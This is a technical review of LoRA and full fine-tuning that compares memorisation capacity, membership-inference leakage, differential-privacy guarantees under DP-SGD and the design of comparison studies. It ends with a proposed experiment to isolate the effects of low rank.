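Rank-16 LoRA stores 86% as much information per trained parameter as full fine-tuning, so its total is much smaller mainly because it trains far fewer parameters. Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trained parameter and were still improving when training ended.

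At 2 bits per parameter, a rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes of fully compressed data, which is more than many fine-tuning datasets contain. This is an extrapolation, because Tan and colleagues did not measure models that large. Chen and colleagues' 10,000 lessons, at about 512 tokens each and 1.8 bits per token (the loss that corresponds to a perplexity of 3.49), come to roughly 9 million bits. Their rank-64 adapter had about 21 million parameters, so it could hold the whole dataset twice over even at 1 bit per parameter, which is near the middle of what Tan and colleagues measured in smaller Pythia models after short training. Lack of space is therefore unlikely to explain why the adapter leaked only half as much as full fine-tuning. Slower learning is a better explanation, and if it is correct, a higher learning rate or longer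 training would close part of the gap.

Adapter placement matters because a feed-forward update directly changes the model's internal state at the token where it makes the prediction, while an attention update acts through weighted averages over earlier tokens. With about the same number of parameters, feed-forward adapters stored 1.5 times as much as attention adapters in the small model and more than four times as much in Qwen2.5 0.5B. The Qwen gap is less certain because the attention adapters there were sensitive to the learning rate.

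An adapter can memorise data without a pretrained model. On a randomly initialised network, rank-16 LoRA at first stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the network's outputs were too small to give any token a probability above about 2%. With one added trainable number to scale the outputs, LoRA stored 3.23 bits per parameter, compared with 2.96 on the pretrained network with the same addition.

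### What training puts into that space

The kind of training affects how much of its capacity an adapter uses. Tan and colleagues trained the same rank-4 adapter on 2,000 three-digit additions, once with supervised training on the correct answers and once with reinforcement learning. Accuracy reached about 94% both times, but the adapter stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples with supervised training and about 57 with reinforcement learning.

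The result was starker when the researchers planted secrets in another dataset, using questions such as "What is the code of user80400?" with random numbers as answers. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% of that in eight-digit ones, while reinforcement learning stored none. Reinforcement learning rewards only answers that the model writes, and the model had almost no chance of guessing an eight-digit number. Even for a two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the data, the model got at most 10 of its 1,536 attempts right.

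The eight-digit codes also show how repetition increases the risk of leakage. Each code contains 26.4 bits, so a blind guess succeeds about once in 90 million tries. After supervised training on a single copy, the adapter had stored 4.5 bits per code on average. With four copies it had stored 18.9 bits, leaving 7.5 bits of uncertainty, or a one-in-180 chance of guessing the code. With 16 copies, only 2.6 bits of uncertainty remained, or a chance of about one in six. Removing duplicates before training is therefore an easy precaution.

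### Rank, dropout and layer choice

Lowering the rank reduces leakage, but in Chen and colleagues' results each reduction also lowered performance. Wang and Li found that rank had a much weaker effect on copying. Across six LoRA settings on GPT-2, with ranks from 4 to 32, average similarity to the training text stayed between 0.45 and 0.48. The highest value was at rank 4, in the run with the largest α relative to rank, so a low rank may protect less when this ratio is high.

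Dropout looks more promising, but only at rates that hardly anyone uses. Ran and colleagues tested different dropout rates on Llama 2. The table shows the AUC of the best attack and the average loss on new examples. A lower loss is better for the user.

| Dropout rate | AUC, news | Loss, news | AUC, medical | Loss, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.764 | 1.099 | 0.779 | 0.952 |
| 5% | 0.765 | 1.098 | 0.775 | 0.950 |
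| 25% | 0.758 | 1.098 | 0.776 | 0.953 |
| 85% | 0.686 | 1.096 | 0.736 | 0.955 |
| 95% | 0.610 | 1.098 | 0.691 | 0.959 |
| 99% | 0.553 | 1.108 | 0.602 | 0.970 |

The 10% rate most common in the 2024 census of adapters would make almost no difference. At 95%, leakage fell sharply and the loss barely changed. But this loss covers the whole text, most of which is the news item or exam question, so it may not reflect a drop in the accuracy of the answers. Anyone who tries such a high rate should measure accuracy directly.

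Leaving some matrices untrained also reduces leakage. Llama's feed-forward network has two matrices that expand the vector, called gate and up, and one that shrinks it again, called down. Ran and colleagues adjusted the rank so that each choice of matrices to train had roughly the same number of trained parameters.

| Matrices trained on AG News | Rank | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 4 | 0.765 |
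| Gate and up | 9 | 0.739 |
| Attention and down | 6 | 0.620 |
| Attention | 8 | 0.601 |
| Down | 18 | 0.585 |

Attention layers leaked less than the feed-forward network as a whole, which matches the capacity measurements. Nearly all of the feed-forward network's extra risk came from its gate and up matrices. Leaving those two out reduced performance slightly on news and chat and moderately on medical questions. Most published adapters train all seven matrices, which leaked the most in this test. Training all seven also tends to help LoRA learn, so users can't expect to avoid the risk without losing some performance.

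Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had no noticeable effect on leakage or performance. The number of passes over the training data had a large effect. Over ten passes, the loss on new examples first fell and then rose, while the attacks kept improving until the best came close to perfect on Llama 2. Stopping when the validation loss is lowest therefore gives the user a better model and exposes less about the people in the data than training for longer. Some leakage remains, since Ilić and colleagues picked their models that way and still identified many records.

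Users can also change the data. SOFT, a defence proposed by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, paraphrases the training examples that most influence the model. When Chen and colleagues applied it to full fine-tuning, the AUC of their attack fell from 0.837 to 0.494, no better than guessing, and perplexity stayed at 3.48. On this dataset, full fine-tuning with SOFT leaked less than LoRA at any rank and performed better. However, a membership test on the original wording can miss sensitive information that remains in the paraphrase, such as a patient's diagnosis.

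## Does a low-rank update give a privacy guarantee?

LoRA on its own gives no privacy guarantee. Its random starting values can't hide a record from an attacker who already knows the rest of the data, although some researchers have argued that they act like the noise in private training. Users who want a guarantee can train LoRA with DP-SGD. LoRA's small number of parameters reduces the computing resources needed for private training and sometimes improves accuracy.

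### What differential privacy promises

Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Changing one record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. Smaller ε and δ mean stronger privacy.

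Suppose an attack flags Ann's record 1% of the time when it isn't in the training data. If her record is in the data, the attack can flag it at most 2.7% of the time with ε = 1. That limit rises to about 55% with ε = 4 and above 99.9% with ε = 8. *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (Dadsetan and Rudzicz, 2025) gives 0.5 to 8 as the usual range of ε in language work, so the upper end of normal practice guarantees very little against this attack. Real attacks usually succeed much less often than the limit allows.

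The usual δ, about one divided by the number of records, permits weak privacy protection. A procedure that published one randomly chosen record out of 10,000 would satisfy differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000.

Changing a model after training it with differential privacy can't weaken the guarantee, unless the changes use the private data again. Merging or sharing a privately trained adapter therefore leaves the guarantee intact. But the guarantee applies to each record, and one person may have several. Patients in Bossy and colleagues' medical data had more than four records each on average. For a patient with four records, an ε of 1 per record becomes an ε of 4, which is weaker protection.

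### One step of DP-SGD

At each step of DP-SGD, the software picks a random batch of B examples and computes a separate gradient for each. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit C to length C, adds the gradients together, adds noise to every entry of the sum, and divides by B:

noisy gradient = (Σ clip(gᵢ, C) + noise) / B

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier. Averaging first, then adding noise with standard deviation σC/B, gives the same result.

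Suppose the clipping limit C is 1 and three examples have gradients (3, 4), (0.3, 0.4) and (0, −2). The first has length 5 and shrinks to (0.6, 0.8), the second stays the same, and the third becomes (0, −1). They add up to (0.9, 0.2). If the noise is (−0.5, 0.8), the noisy sum is (0.4, 1.0), and dividing by 3 gives an average of about (0.13, 0.33) for the model update. Without clipping or noise, the average would have been (1.1, 0.8). Removing any one example changes the clipped sum by at most 1. With σ = 1, the noise in each entry is typically about that large, so it's hard to tell whether that example was included.

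Each step adds to the privacy loss. A program called a privacy accountant adds up this loss and calculates how large σ must be for a chosen ε and δ, given the number of steps and the share of the data in each batch.

Adding noise for privacy also slows learning. When Dadsetan and Rudzicz trained RoBERTa with C = 10, the noise barely changed the final validation loss, but the model took longer to reach it. Clipping and noise can hurt small groups most, as described in the first section.

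### The argument that LoRA is already noisy

Malekmohammadi and Farnadi (2026), in *Lora Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching*, argue that LoRA contains this kind of noise already. The randomness comes from A, which starts with random values while B starts at zero. Let G be the gradient that full fine-tuning would use for a weight matrix W. LoRA's gradient for B is then GAᵀ. If A stays frozen at its starting values, the total change to W after T steps is

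ΔW = −η(G₁ + G₂ + … + G_T)AᵀA

(leaving out LoRA's scaling factor). Ordinary full fine-tuning has the same form without AᵀA.

If the entries of A have variance 1/r, AᵀA equals the identity matrix on average. So each step uses the true gradient G plus an error, G(AᵀA − I), that averages to zero. In a wide layer, the error in each row of the gradient roughly follows a bell curve, like the noise in DP-SGD.

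The variance of the error is inversely proportional to the rank r, so a lower rank means more noise. In a layer of width 768, the error in a row is typically about √(768/16) ≈ 7 times as long as the row at rank 16, and 3.5 times at rank 64.

The last part of the argument derives a privacy bound from this resemblance. If G is the sum of the gradients over all steps, each column of GAᵀ is a random draw from a multidimensional Gaussian whose shape depends on GGᵀ. Changing one training record changes that shape slightly. If the change is small compared with the Gaussian's width in its narrowest direction, the distributions for the original and changed datasets overlap enough to give a finite ε. This ε is smaller with a lower rank, a larger batch or fewer steps.

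### Where the premises fail

The theorem requires A to stay frozen, but most users train both matrices. Once B is no longer zero, the data changes A too, so A stops being independent noise and the formula above is only an approximation.

It also assumes that the trainer releases only the final combined weights, but an adapter file contains A. If A was frozen during training, an attacker with the file can calculate which B a suspected dataset would produce. The order of the batches is almost the only remaining source of randomness.

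The proof also needs every example's gradient to stay within a limit C. DP-SGD enforces this limit by clipping, but ordinary LoRA training has no such step, so a gradient may exceed it.

The most demanding condition is that G must have some strength in every direction, so that the smallest eigenvalue of GGᵀ, λ, is well above zero. Dadsetan and Rudzicz point out that real gradients are concentrated in a few directions, which makes λ tiny. With no added noise, the theorem requires

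Γ = (ηβ/4) × bλ / (C²T((1 + ηβ)^T − 1)) > 1

where b is the batch size and β limits how quickly the gradient can change. For a matrix with n rows, λ can't exceed the average eigenvalue, which is at most T²C²/n. The term (1 + ηβ)^T − 1 is at least Tηβ. Substituting both gives Γ ≤ b/(4n). GPT-2's query matrices have 768 rows, so the batch would need more than 3,072 examples. Malekmohammadi and Farnadi used batches of 8 and 16 in their GPT-2 experiments, which means that their theorem doesn't cover their own models. To prove an ε of 8 with their formula, at rank 16 in 12 layers and δ = 0.00001, they would need a batch of more than 800,000.

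### A proof that the noise is not enough

A month before that version appeared, *LoRA and Privacy* (Hu, Düngler and colleagues, 2026) proved that releasing GAᵀA without added noise isn't differentially private for any ε. This is because the same random numbers appear in both Aᵀ and A, which leaves a pattern.

For example, suppose an attacker knows that G has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) without Ann's record, and rows (1, 0) and (0, 2) with it. AᵀA is always symmetric, so its top-right and bottom-left entries are equal. Without Ann's record, the released matrix is AᵀA itself, and those two entries match. With her record, the bottom row doubles, so the bottom-left entry is twice the top-right one. The attacker only has to compare two numbers, whatever A was. (The test fails if both are exactly zero, which has probability zero.)

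Malekmohammadi and Farnadi's basic bound applies to GAᵀ, which uses A once. It doesn't extend to GAᵀA, because multiplying by A again reuses the hidden random numbers and so isn't ordinary post-processing. Hu, Düngler and colleagues also show that standard LoRA fails the privacy definition, since its first step changes only B and is therefore identical to the first step with A frozen. They found that a random projection can protect a single vector if changing one record barely changes the vector's direction, but LoRA's gradients are matrices.

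They then attacked LoRA without added noise in 2,000 trials on CIFAR-10 images. The attacker knew every training record except one and could choose that one to be especially revealing. The attack's AUC was above 0.996 at every rank from 16 to 512. Differential privacy has to hold against this kind of attacker. The attackers in the previous section knew less and mostly looked for ordinary records, so the lower leakage they found doesn't contradict this result.

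### LoRA next to DP-SGD

Das, Kolling and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, compare LoRA with DP-SGD in practice. They argue that memorising a software licence shouldn't count as a privacy leak, so they measure privacy by the loss on only the sensitive tokens in the training data, such as names and order numbers (higher is more private). They measure utility by the loss on non-sensitive tokens in new data (lower is better). GPT-4 marked the sensitive tokens, and 75% of survey participants judged its markings accurate.

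The researchers tuned Pythia 1B, Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B for 50 passes through each of two datasets, one of simulated customer-service chats and one of artificial student biographies. Full fine-tuning quickly learned the sensitive tokens. LoRA was about as private as DP-SGD for most of the training, then became less private, especially in the larger models. It also kept its utility in the two largest models, where DP-SGD did poorly. DP-SGD used 1.33 times as much computation as full fine-tuning, and LoRA about 0.65 times.

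The DP-SGD models may not have been very private, though. The best setting had a noise multiplier of 0.1. By the usual definition, this means the noise in each entry is a tenth of what one example can contribute, and a single step on Ann's record would allow an ε of nearly 100. (The paper's formula adds the noise after averaging, which would make the noise stronger.) Matching such a model on measured leakage is therefore little evidence of a useful guarantee.

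Das, Kolling and colleagues conjecture that LoRA protects records because projecting a gradient onto a few directions can only shorten it, which reduces each record's influence. But reducing a record's influence doesn't by itself hide the record. Halving every gradient would also halve each record's influence, and an attacker could undo that by doubling the result. DP-SGD hides records by adding noise that is large compared with the most any record can contribute.

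### Why a low attack score is not a bound

An attack gives only a lower bound on how much a model leaks, because a better attack, or the same attack on other data, may find more. Differential privacy limits how much any attack, including one not yet invented, can reveal about any record.

Malekmohammadi and Farnadi illustrate the difference experimentally. They tuned GPT-2 with rank-16 LoRA on three text collections and measured the attack's true positive rate at 1% false positives. It was 2.7% on medical papers, 8.1% on Enron emails and 59.9% on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Freezing A, as their theorem requires, lowered these rates only to 2.4%, 4.5% and 55.6%. A 55.6% true positive rate at 1% false positives rules out an ε much below 4, which testing on the medical papers alone would not have revealed.

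### Training LoRA with DP-SGD

To combine LoRA with differential privacy, the software freezes the base model, computes each example's gradient for the LoRA matrices alone, clips those gradients and adds noise. The guarantee means the same as it does with full fine-tuning, and ε doesn't depend on the number of trained parameters.

Training fewer parameters can still help, because noise is added to every trained parameter. For p parameters, the total noise has length of about σC√p. In the earlier example model, full fine-tuning trains about 6.4 billion weights, so the noise has length 80,000 when σ and C are both 1. Rank-8 LoRA on the query and value matrices trains 4,194,304 parameters, which reduces the length to 2,048. For comparison, the clipped gradients of 1,000 examples add up to a length of at most 1,000. Noise harms large models less than these figures suggest, because their gradients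 are concentrated in a few directions, but the difference is still considerable.

Storing one example's gradient at four bytes per number takes about 26 GB of memory for the whole example model and 17 MB for its LoRA matrices.

*Efficient and Private* (Ma, Passerat-Palmbach and Usynin, 2024) measured the accuracy of DistilBERT, a small language model, on IMDb film reviews and the time for one pass through the data. The table shows the results. LoRA used rank 8, and the adapters had a bottleneck of 32.

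| Method | No DP | ε = 8 | ε = 4 | ε = 1 | Seconds, no DP | Seconds, DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 91.3% | 84.9% | 84.3% | 83.6% | 753 | 1,667 |
| LoRA | 90.7% | 85.9% | 85.3% | 84.7% | 652 | 698 |
| Bottleneck adapters | 87.6% | 75.6% | 74.8% | 73.8% | 657 | 696 |

Private training more than doubled the time for full fine-tuning but added only 7% for LoRA. LoRA lost about 5 points of accuracy at ε = 8 and only about 1 more at ε = 1, so the much stronger guarantee may be worth choosing if the first loss is acceptable. On QNLI at ε = 4, LoRA and full fine-tuning were about equal, with 76.0% and 76.4%. The adapters had slightly fewer parameters than LoRA but did far worse on both tasks, so a low parameter count alone doesn't ensure good accuracy under private training.

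Ma and colleagues also tested for memorisation by giving 30 training examples the wrong label. After ordinary full fine-tuning, the model reproduced the wrong label for over 45% of these examples on IMDb and about 60% on QNLI, while the PEFT models stayed below 40% on QNLI. Private training reduced signs of memorisation for every method.

One paper concludes that differential privacy works less well with PEFT than with full fine-tuning, because measured leakage fell less. The smaller drop doesn't mean that LoRA's guarantee was weaker. Before private training, the attack AUC on IMDb was 0.59 for full fine-tuning but only 0.52 for LoRA, which could hardly fall further because random guessing gives 0.5.

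Using DP-SGD on both LoRA matrices adds noise to each, and the model multiplies that noise together when it multiplies B by A. *Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix* (2025) derives the resulting extra term. When the noise's standard deviation doubles, the average squared size of this term grows 16-fold, compared with fourfold for the ordinary noise. The extra term harms accuracy but not privacy. Freezing A removes it but limits what LoRA can learn.

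When training adds noise, LoRA's random projection can strengthen the privacy guarantee. At rank 16 in a layer of width 4,096, a random projection keeps on average 1/256 of the squared length of any fixed change to the gradient, or roughly a sixteenth of its length, so the same noise hides the change better. Hu, Düngler and colleagues used this to prove a tighter bound for a method that adds noise before projecting, whereas private LoRA normally adds it afterwards. When they trained the final layer of an image classifier, their method was more accurate than DP-SGD at low ε, but DP-SGD was as good or slightly better at high ε.

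### Different leakage at the same ε

Two models with the same ε have the same worst-case limit on leakage, but one may leak more than the other in practice. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found that leakage rises as the tuning data get closer to the pretraining data. They mainly used Pythia 1B, whose pretraining data are public. The close data were books, code and emails from the same collection, and the distant data were chat conversations and German Wikipedia articles. They kept validation losses similar across tuning methods.

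The table shows the average AUC of their strongest attack, which uses a shadow model. Head tuning trains only the final layer.

| Method | Distant, no DP | Distant, ε = 8 | Distant, ε = 0.1 | Close, no DP | Close, ε = 8 | Close, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| LoRA | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Prefix tuning | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
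| Head tuning | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Without DP-SGD, LoRA gave almost no protection against this attack. With DP-SGD at ε = 8, the average over the four methods was 0.73 on distant data and 0.78 on close data. Books that Pythia had seen in pretraining leaked about as much as unseen books from the same source, so a book's similarity to the pretraining data seems to matter more than whether Pythia had already seen it.

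However, prefix tuning accounts for the whole difference at ε = 8. Without it, the average is slightly lower on close data. At ε = 0.1, if training records are chosen at random and δ is tiny, no attack can have an expected AUC above e^0.1/(1 + e^0.1), or about 0.525, yet most of the scores in the table are well above that. Either the private training didn't achieve the stated ε, or the attack detected something else, such as a difference between the training texts and the comparison texts.

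A simpler attack, which uses the original Pythia model as its reference, stayed within the limit at ε = 0.1. At ε = 8, its average AUC was 0.51 on distant data and 0.55 on close data, and all four methods leaked more on the close data. These results support the main finding better, though they suggest the effect is small.

LoRA also leaked less than full fine-tuning when the two performed about equally well. On German Wikipedia at ε = 8, the attack AUC was 0.77 for a LoRA model with a perplexity of 14.27 and 0.82 for a fully fine-tuned model with a perplexity of 14.60. These figures come from the strongest attack, so the same doubt applies to them.

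DP-SGD during fine-tuning protects only the tuning data. After private tuning with LoRA, Pythia could still reproduce most of the pretraining passages it had memorised.

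## Are the comparisons fair, and do they cover actual use?

Few comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning are controlled well enough to show whether a difference comes from LoRA's low rank or from the model learning less. The comparisons cover the method that nearly everyone uses, but most include no model larger than 8 billion parameters, and several apply LoRA only to the attention matrices, which is no longer common practice.

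The table shows the design of nine of the main studies. "Searched" means the researchers tried several learning rates for each method and kept the best one.

| Study | Property | PEFT methods | Model sizes | Full fine-tuning? | Utility matched? | Learning rates, LoRA and full | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, 2024 | Fairness, calibration, membership inference | LoRA | 86M to 7B | Yes | Yes, and training loss for membership inference | Not reported | 5 for classification |
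| Das, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024 | Toxicity, class gaps | LoRA | Up to 7B | Yes | No | One rate given for toxicity | Mostly 1 |
| Taraghi and colleagues, 2025 | Refusals, stereotyping | LoRA, IA3, prompt tuning, P-tuning | 7B to 8B | No | No, but they removed very poor models | Same preset rates for all PEFT methods | 3 |
| Cao and colleagues, 2026 | Refusals | LoRA | Up to 13B | On two 8B models | No, same number of updates | Separate, ratio of 10 | 3 |
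| Li and colleagues, 2025 | Altered images, new image styles | LoRA, adapters, Compacter, IA3, BitFit | 86M | Yes | Compared whole training runs | Searched | Not reported |
| Liang and colleagues, 2025 | Wrong labels, backdoors | LoRA | BERT-large, 3B | Yes | No rule stated | Separate, ratio of 10 | 5 |
| Wang and Li, 2025 | Copied text | LoRA, head tuning | 124M to 8B | GPT-2 only | No | One rate given for all GPT-2 runs | Not reported |
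| Ran and colleagues, 2025 | Membership inference | Mainly LoRA | 1.5B to 7B | No | No | No full fine-tuning | 1 |
| Alderete and colleagues, 2026 | Accuracy at flagging unsafe prompts | LoRA | 400M | Yes | Accuracy was the outcome | Searched for the encoder | 9 to 15 |

Of the studies here, only the encoder test by Alderete and colleagues had a full fine-tuning baseline, a learning-rate search and more than five runs, and it mainly measured accuracy. The closest equivalent among leakage studies is the federated-learning experiment by Bossy and colleagues, which tuned the learning rate for every model and reached similar accuracy with both methods.

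Setting LoRA's learning rate to ten times that of full fine-tuning is better than using the same rate for both, but it doesn't replace a search. In the search by Li and colleagues, LoRA's best rate was about 17 times that of full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, five times on Caltech-256 and half on Stanford Dogs. These figures are uncertain because LoRA's best rate was the highest one they tried on three of the five datasets, so a higher one might have worked better.

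Comparisons with only one run per method are also unreliable. Alderete and colleagues cite a simulation by Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) in which such comparisons found a false improvement about one time in ten and missed three out of four real ones.

### How slow learning can look like an effect of low rank

Suppose a clinic tunes a chat model on 1,000 patient records, of which 900 come from a common group and 100 from a rare one. The base model is right about 50% of patients in each group, and a model that has learned everything would be right about 90%. Each group needs its own correction, which training learns at a speed proportional to the group's share of the data. After an amount of training t, the model has learned this fraction of a group's correction:

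1 − e^(−share × t)

Suppose also that each one-unit increase in t reduces refusals by one per 100 harmful requests and raises an attack's true positive rate, at a 1% false positive rate, by half a percentage point. Full fine-tuning reaches t = 20. LoRA reaches only t = 2 because it uses the same learning rate, which is too low for it.

| Model | t | Accuracy, common group | Accuracy, rare group | Harmful requests refused | Training records identified |
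|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 50% | 50% | 95% | 1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 20 | 90% | 85% | 75% | 11% |
| LoRA, same learning rate | 2 | 83% | 57% | 93% | 2% |
| Full fine-tuning, stopped early | 2 | 83% | 57% | 93% | 2% |
| LoRA, higher learning rate | 20 | 90% | 85% | 75% | 11% |

The calculation doesn't include rank, and the two methods give the same results if full fine-tuning stops early or LoRA learns faster. Someone who compared only the second and third rows would miss this and conclude that LoRA protects privacy and refusals but is unfair to the rare group, since the gap between groups is 26 points with LoRA and 5 with full fine-tuning.

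Real training is messier than this example, and low rank may have its own effects. The example shows only that one badly chosen learning rate can produce all three findings. That could explain Wang and Li's GPT-2 results, because their experiments used a single learning rate.

### Which models should count as equal?

Researchers can compare LoRA and full fine-tuning at the same training loss, the same test performance or the same number of training steps. Which method looks better can depend on this choice.

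Comparing models at the same training loss tests whether two models that fit their training data equally well also behave alike. Ding and colleagues did this for membership inference. Models matched this way can still leak different amounts. If both have a training loss of 1.0, but the loss on new records is 1.1 for one and 1.3 for the other, an attacker can more easily tell which records the second was trained on. However, matching on training loss can hide a real advantage of LoRA if LoRA fits its training records less closely at the same test accuracy. It may also require training one of the models for much longer than anyone would in practice.

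Matching models on test performance is better for someone who needs a certain level of accuracy and wants to know which method reaches it with less harm. But two models can match on one test and differ on the data that matters, as may have happened with the exam questions and patient records in the experiment by Bossy and colleagues. Researchers can also produce a false match by choosing the best version of each model on the same data they use to report results. According to Alderete and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found in 2022 that earlier studies claiming equal performance had often done this. With separate data for the choice and 10 to 20 runs per method, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

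The test must also be able to detect learning. Wang and Li tuned GPT-2 on medical dialogues and measured how much its answers overlapped with the reference answers. One overlap score was 0.081 before tuning, 0.084 after full fine-tuning on 10,000 examples and 0.082 after LoRA. By this measure, the two tuned models nearly match each other, but they also nearly match the untuned model. Yet full fine-tuning had clearly changed the model, since its samples had become much more similar to the training text.

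Comparing methods after the same number of steps helps users predict the results of a fixed training schedule. They can learn little about the methods themselves this way, because one LoRA step and one full fine-tuning step can change a model by very different amounts. Experiments by Qi and colleagues showed that the steps must at least use the same batch size.

Li and colleagues compared whole training runs instead of choosing a single point. This is more informative, as long as readers can see the curves and not just a single score for each.

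### What PEFT benchmarks count

Benchmarks could supply the missing controls, but those for PEFT mostly measure task performance and use of computing resources. The survey *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Large Models* (2024) called for a standard benchmark so that researchers could compare performance and efficiency fairly. Its proposal doesn't mention fairness, robustness or privacy.

Belanec, Pecher and colleagues (2025), in *PEFT-Bench*, built such a benchmark. It tests seven PEFT methods on 27 datasets of language understanding, mathematics and programming, using Llama 3 8B. Earlier surveys had also run performance tests, but mostly on older kinds of language model. The new benchmark combines task performance with three costs:

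score = performance × 1/(1 + P/500 million) × 1/(1 + F/10 trillion) × 1/(1 + M/94 GB)

The final score penalises a method for the number of parameters it trains (P), the extra arithmetic operations when the model runs (F), and the memory used in training (M). LoRA trained 14.7 million parameters, so its penalty for P is 1/1.029, or about 0.97. The final scores were practically tied, at 60.08 for LoRA, 60.10 for BitFit and 60.19 for LNTuning, which trains only normalisation parameters. The score does not penalise a method for leaking training records or answering harmful requests.

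The benchmark has no fully fine-tuned model, which limits the conclusions we can draw from it, even about performance. All seven methods made Llama worse at GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It solved 79.2% of them before tuning, 69.1% after LoRA and 73.6% after prompt tuning. Belanec and colleagues suggest that PEFT may train too few parameters to improve reasoning. But full fine-tuning on the same short answers might have lowered the score just as much, and prompt tuning, which trained far fewer parameters than LoRA, lowered it the least.

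The test was also unfair to prompt-based methods. Every method used a learning rate of 0.00005, which is 1/200 of the rate Qi and colleagues used for prefix tuning. The three prompt-based methods averaged between 45.9 and 51.7 over the 27 datasets, while the untuned model averaged about 57, so training made the model worse on average. Belanec and colleagues acknowledge that these methods probably needed more tuning for each dataset. A trust study that reused these settings would mostly measure the side effects of failed training.

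### How well the evidence matches actual use

At least 96% of published adapters use LoRA, so the studies' focus on it is reasonable. Their LoRA settings are less typical of actual use. Wang and Li adapted only attention matrices, as did Cao and colleagues, while three quarters of the adapters in the 2026 sample also changed the feed-forward matrices. This matters for privacy because feed-forward updates can store more about the training data. Taraghi and colleagues used rank 4, which is rare in the 2026 sample.

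Commercial services also let customers tune models with more than 200 billion parameters, while no model in the table has more than 13 billion. In other studies, Bossy and colleagues measured memorisation in models of up to 70 billion parameters, and Drake and Eberstadt compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in a 32-billion-parameter model. Both found large differences, but each in only one kind of harm, so we can't tell from them how fairness or robustness changes with size.

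None of the nine studies used reinforcement learning, which can work with very small LoRA updates. Results from supervised training may not carry over to it. Tan and colleagues found less memorisation with reinforcement learning, but a reward that favours helpful answers could still weaken refusals.

The nine studies also tested adapters one at a time, but image services let users combine several in one request. The merging studies described earlier looked at safety and backdoors, so researchers would still have to test combined models to find out whether they are less fair or leak more.

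Evidence from languages other than English is patchy. Ding and colleagues trained models to translate from Turkish but measured bias in the English output, and Marek and colleagues tested leakage from German text. Belanec and colleagues see no particular benefit in testing PEFT in several languages, since the methods work the same way in all of them. That may be reasonable for ranking methods by task performance, but it doesn't settle whether refusals survive fine-tuning, because a base model may have learned to refuse much more reliably in English than in, say, Swahili.

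Few people use prompt-based methods, but researchers have tested them more than their share of use would suggest. Taraghi and colleagues tested them for refusals and stereotyping, and Marek and colleagues tested prefix tuning for leakage. *Understanding Robustness of Parameter-Efficient Tuning for Image Classification* (Ruan, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA and two kinds of adapter with visual prompt tuning, which adds trained vectors to an image model's input. It tested the models under direct attack and on images degraded by dropping pixels or patches, shuffling patches and adding noise.

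### How cost limits the evidence

Fully fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 112 GB of memory before activations. Taraghi and colleagues worked mainly on shared university graphics cards with 40 GB each, where jobs had to queue and stop at a time limit. Full fine-tuning would have needed at least three of these cards per model, whereas LoRA fits on one. The team trained 360 models and chose to use their computing resources for more PEFT methods and base models.

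Cost also limits how many runs and learning rates researchers can try. Alderete and colleagues trained the encoder 60 times in their search (two methods, six learning rates and five seeds) before the final comparison. This was practical with 400 million parameters but would be far more expensive with 70 billion. As a result, the best-controlled evidence comes from small models, although the side effects may depend on the quality of the base model.

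But limited memory doesn't justify every missing full fine-tuning baseline. Wang and Li tuned Llama 3.2 1B on an 80 GB GPU. Full fine-tuning would have needed about 20 GB plus activations, so it would probably have fitted. For models with 7 billion parameters, newer methods such as ChunkFT can update every weight using about as much memory as LoRA.

### A comparison that would isolate low rank

To test whether a side effect comes from LoRA's low rank or from its setup, researchers could train one chat model of about 1 billion parameters in three ways: full fine-tuning, LoRA at rank 16, and LoRA at a rank equal to the full width of each matrix. The full-width version can represent any change to the weights but keeps LoRA's starting values and scaling. If low rank causes the side effect, the rank-16 model should differ from both of the others. If the two LoRA models resemble each other and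 differ from the fully fine-tuned one, the cause is more likely to be LoRA's setup. Comparing all three with the untuned model would show how much harm fine-tuning does in general.

All three versions should use the same data and batch size, and both LoRA versions should adapt every attention and feed-forward matrix. The researchers would train each version five times at each of six learning rates and score the runs on separate validation data. If the best rate is the highest or lowest of the six, they should extend the range.

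Researchers should save each model many times during training and make the main comparison at a validation loss that all three versions can reach. They should choose the rule for setting this loss before looking at any side effects. They should also compare the models at equal training loss and at the point where each performs best. If an effect appears only at each model's best point, it probably comes from how much the model learned.

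The outcomes should include:

- accuracy for each group, including a rare group that needs different answers from the majority
- refusals of harmful requests, and wrongful refusals of harmless ones
- accuracy on altered inputs, and calibration on both familiar and unfamiliar questions
- the true positive rate of membership inference at 1% false positives, using shadow models trained by the same method as the target

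The number of runs depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

n = 2 × (2.8σ/d)²

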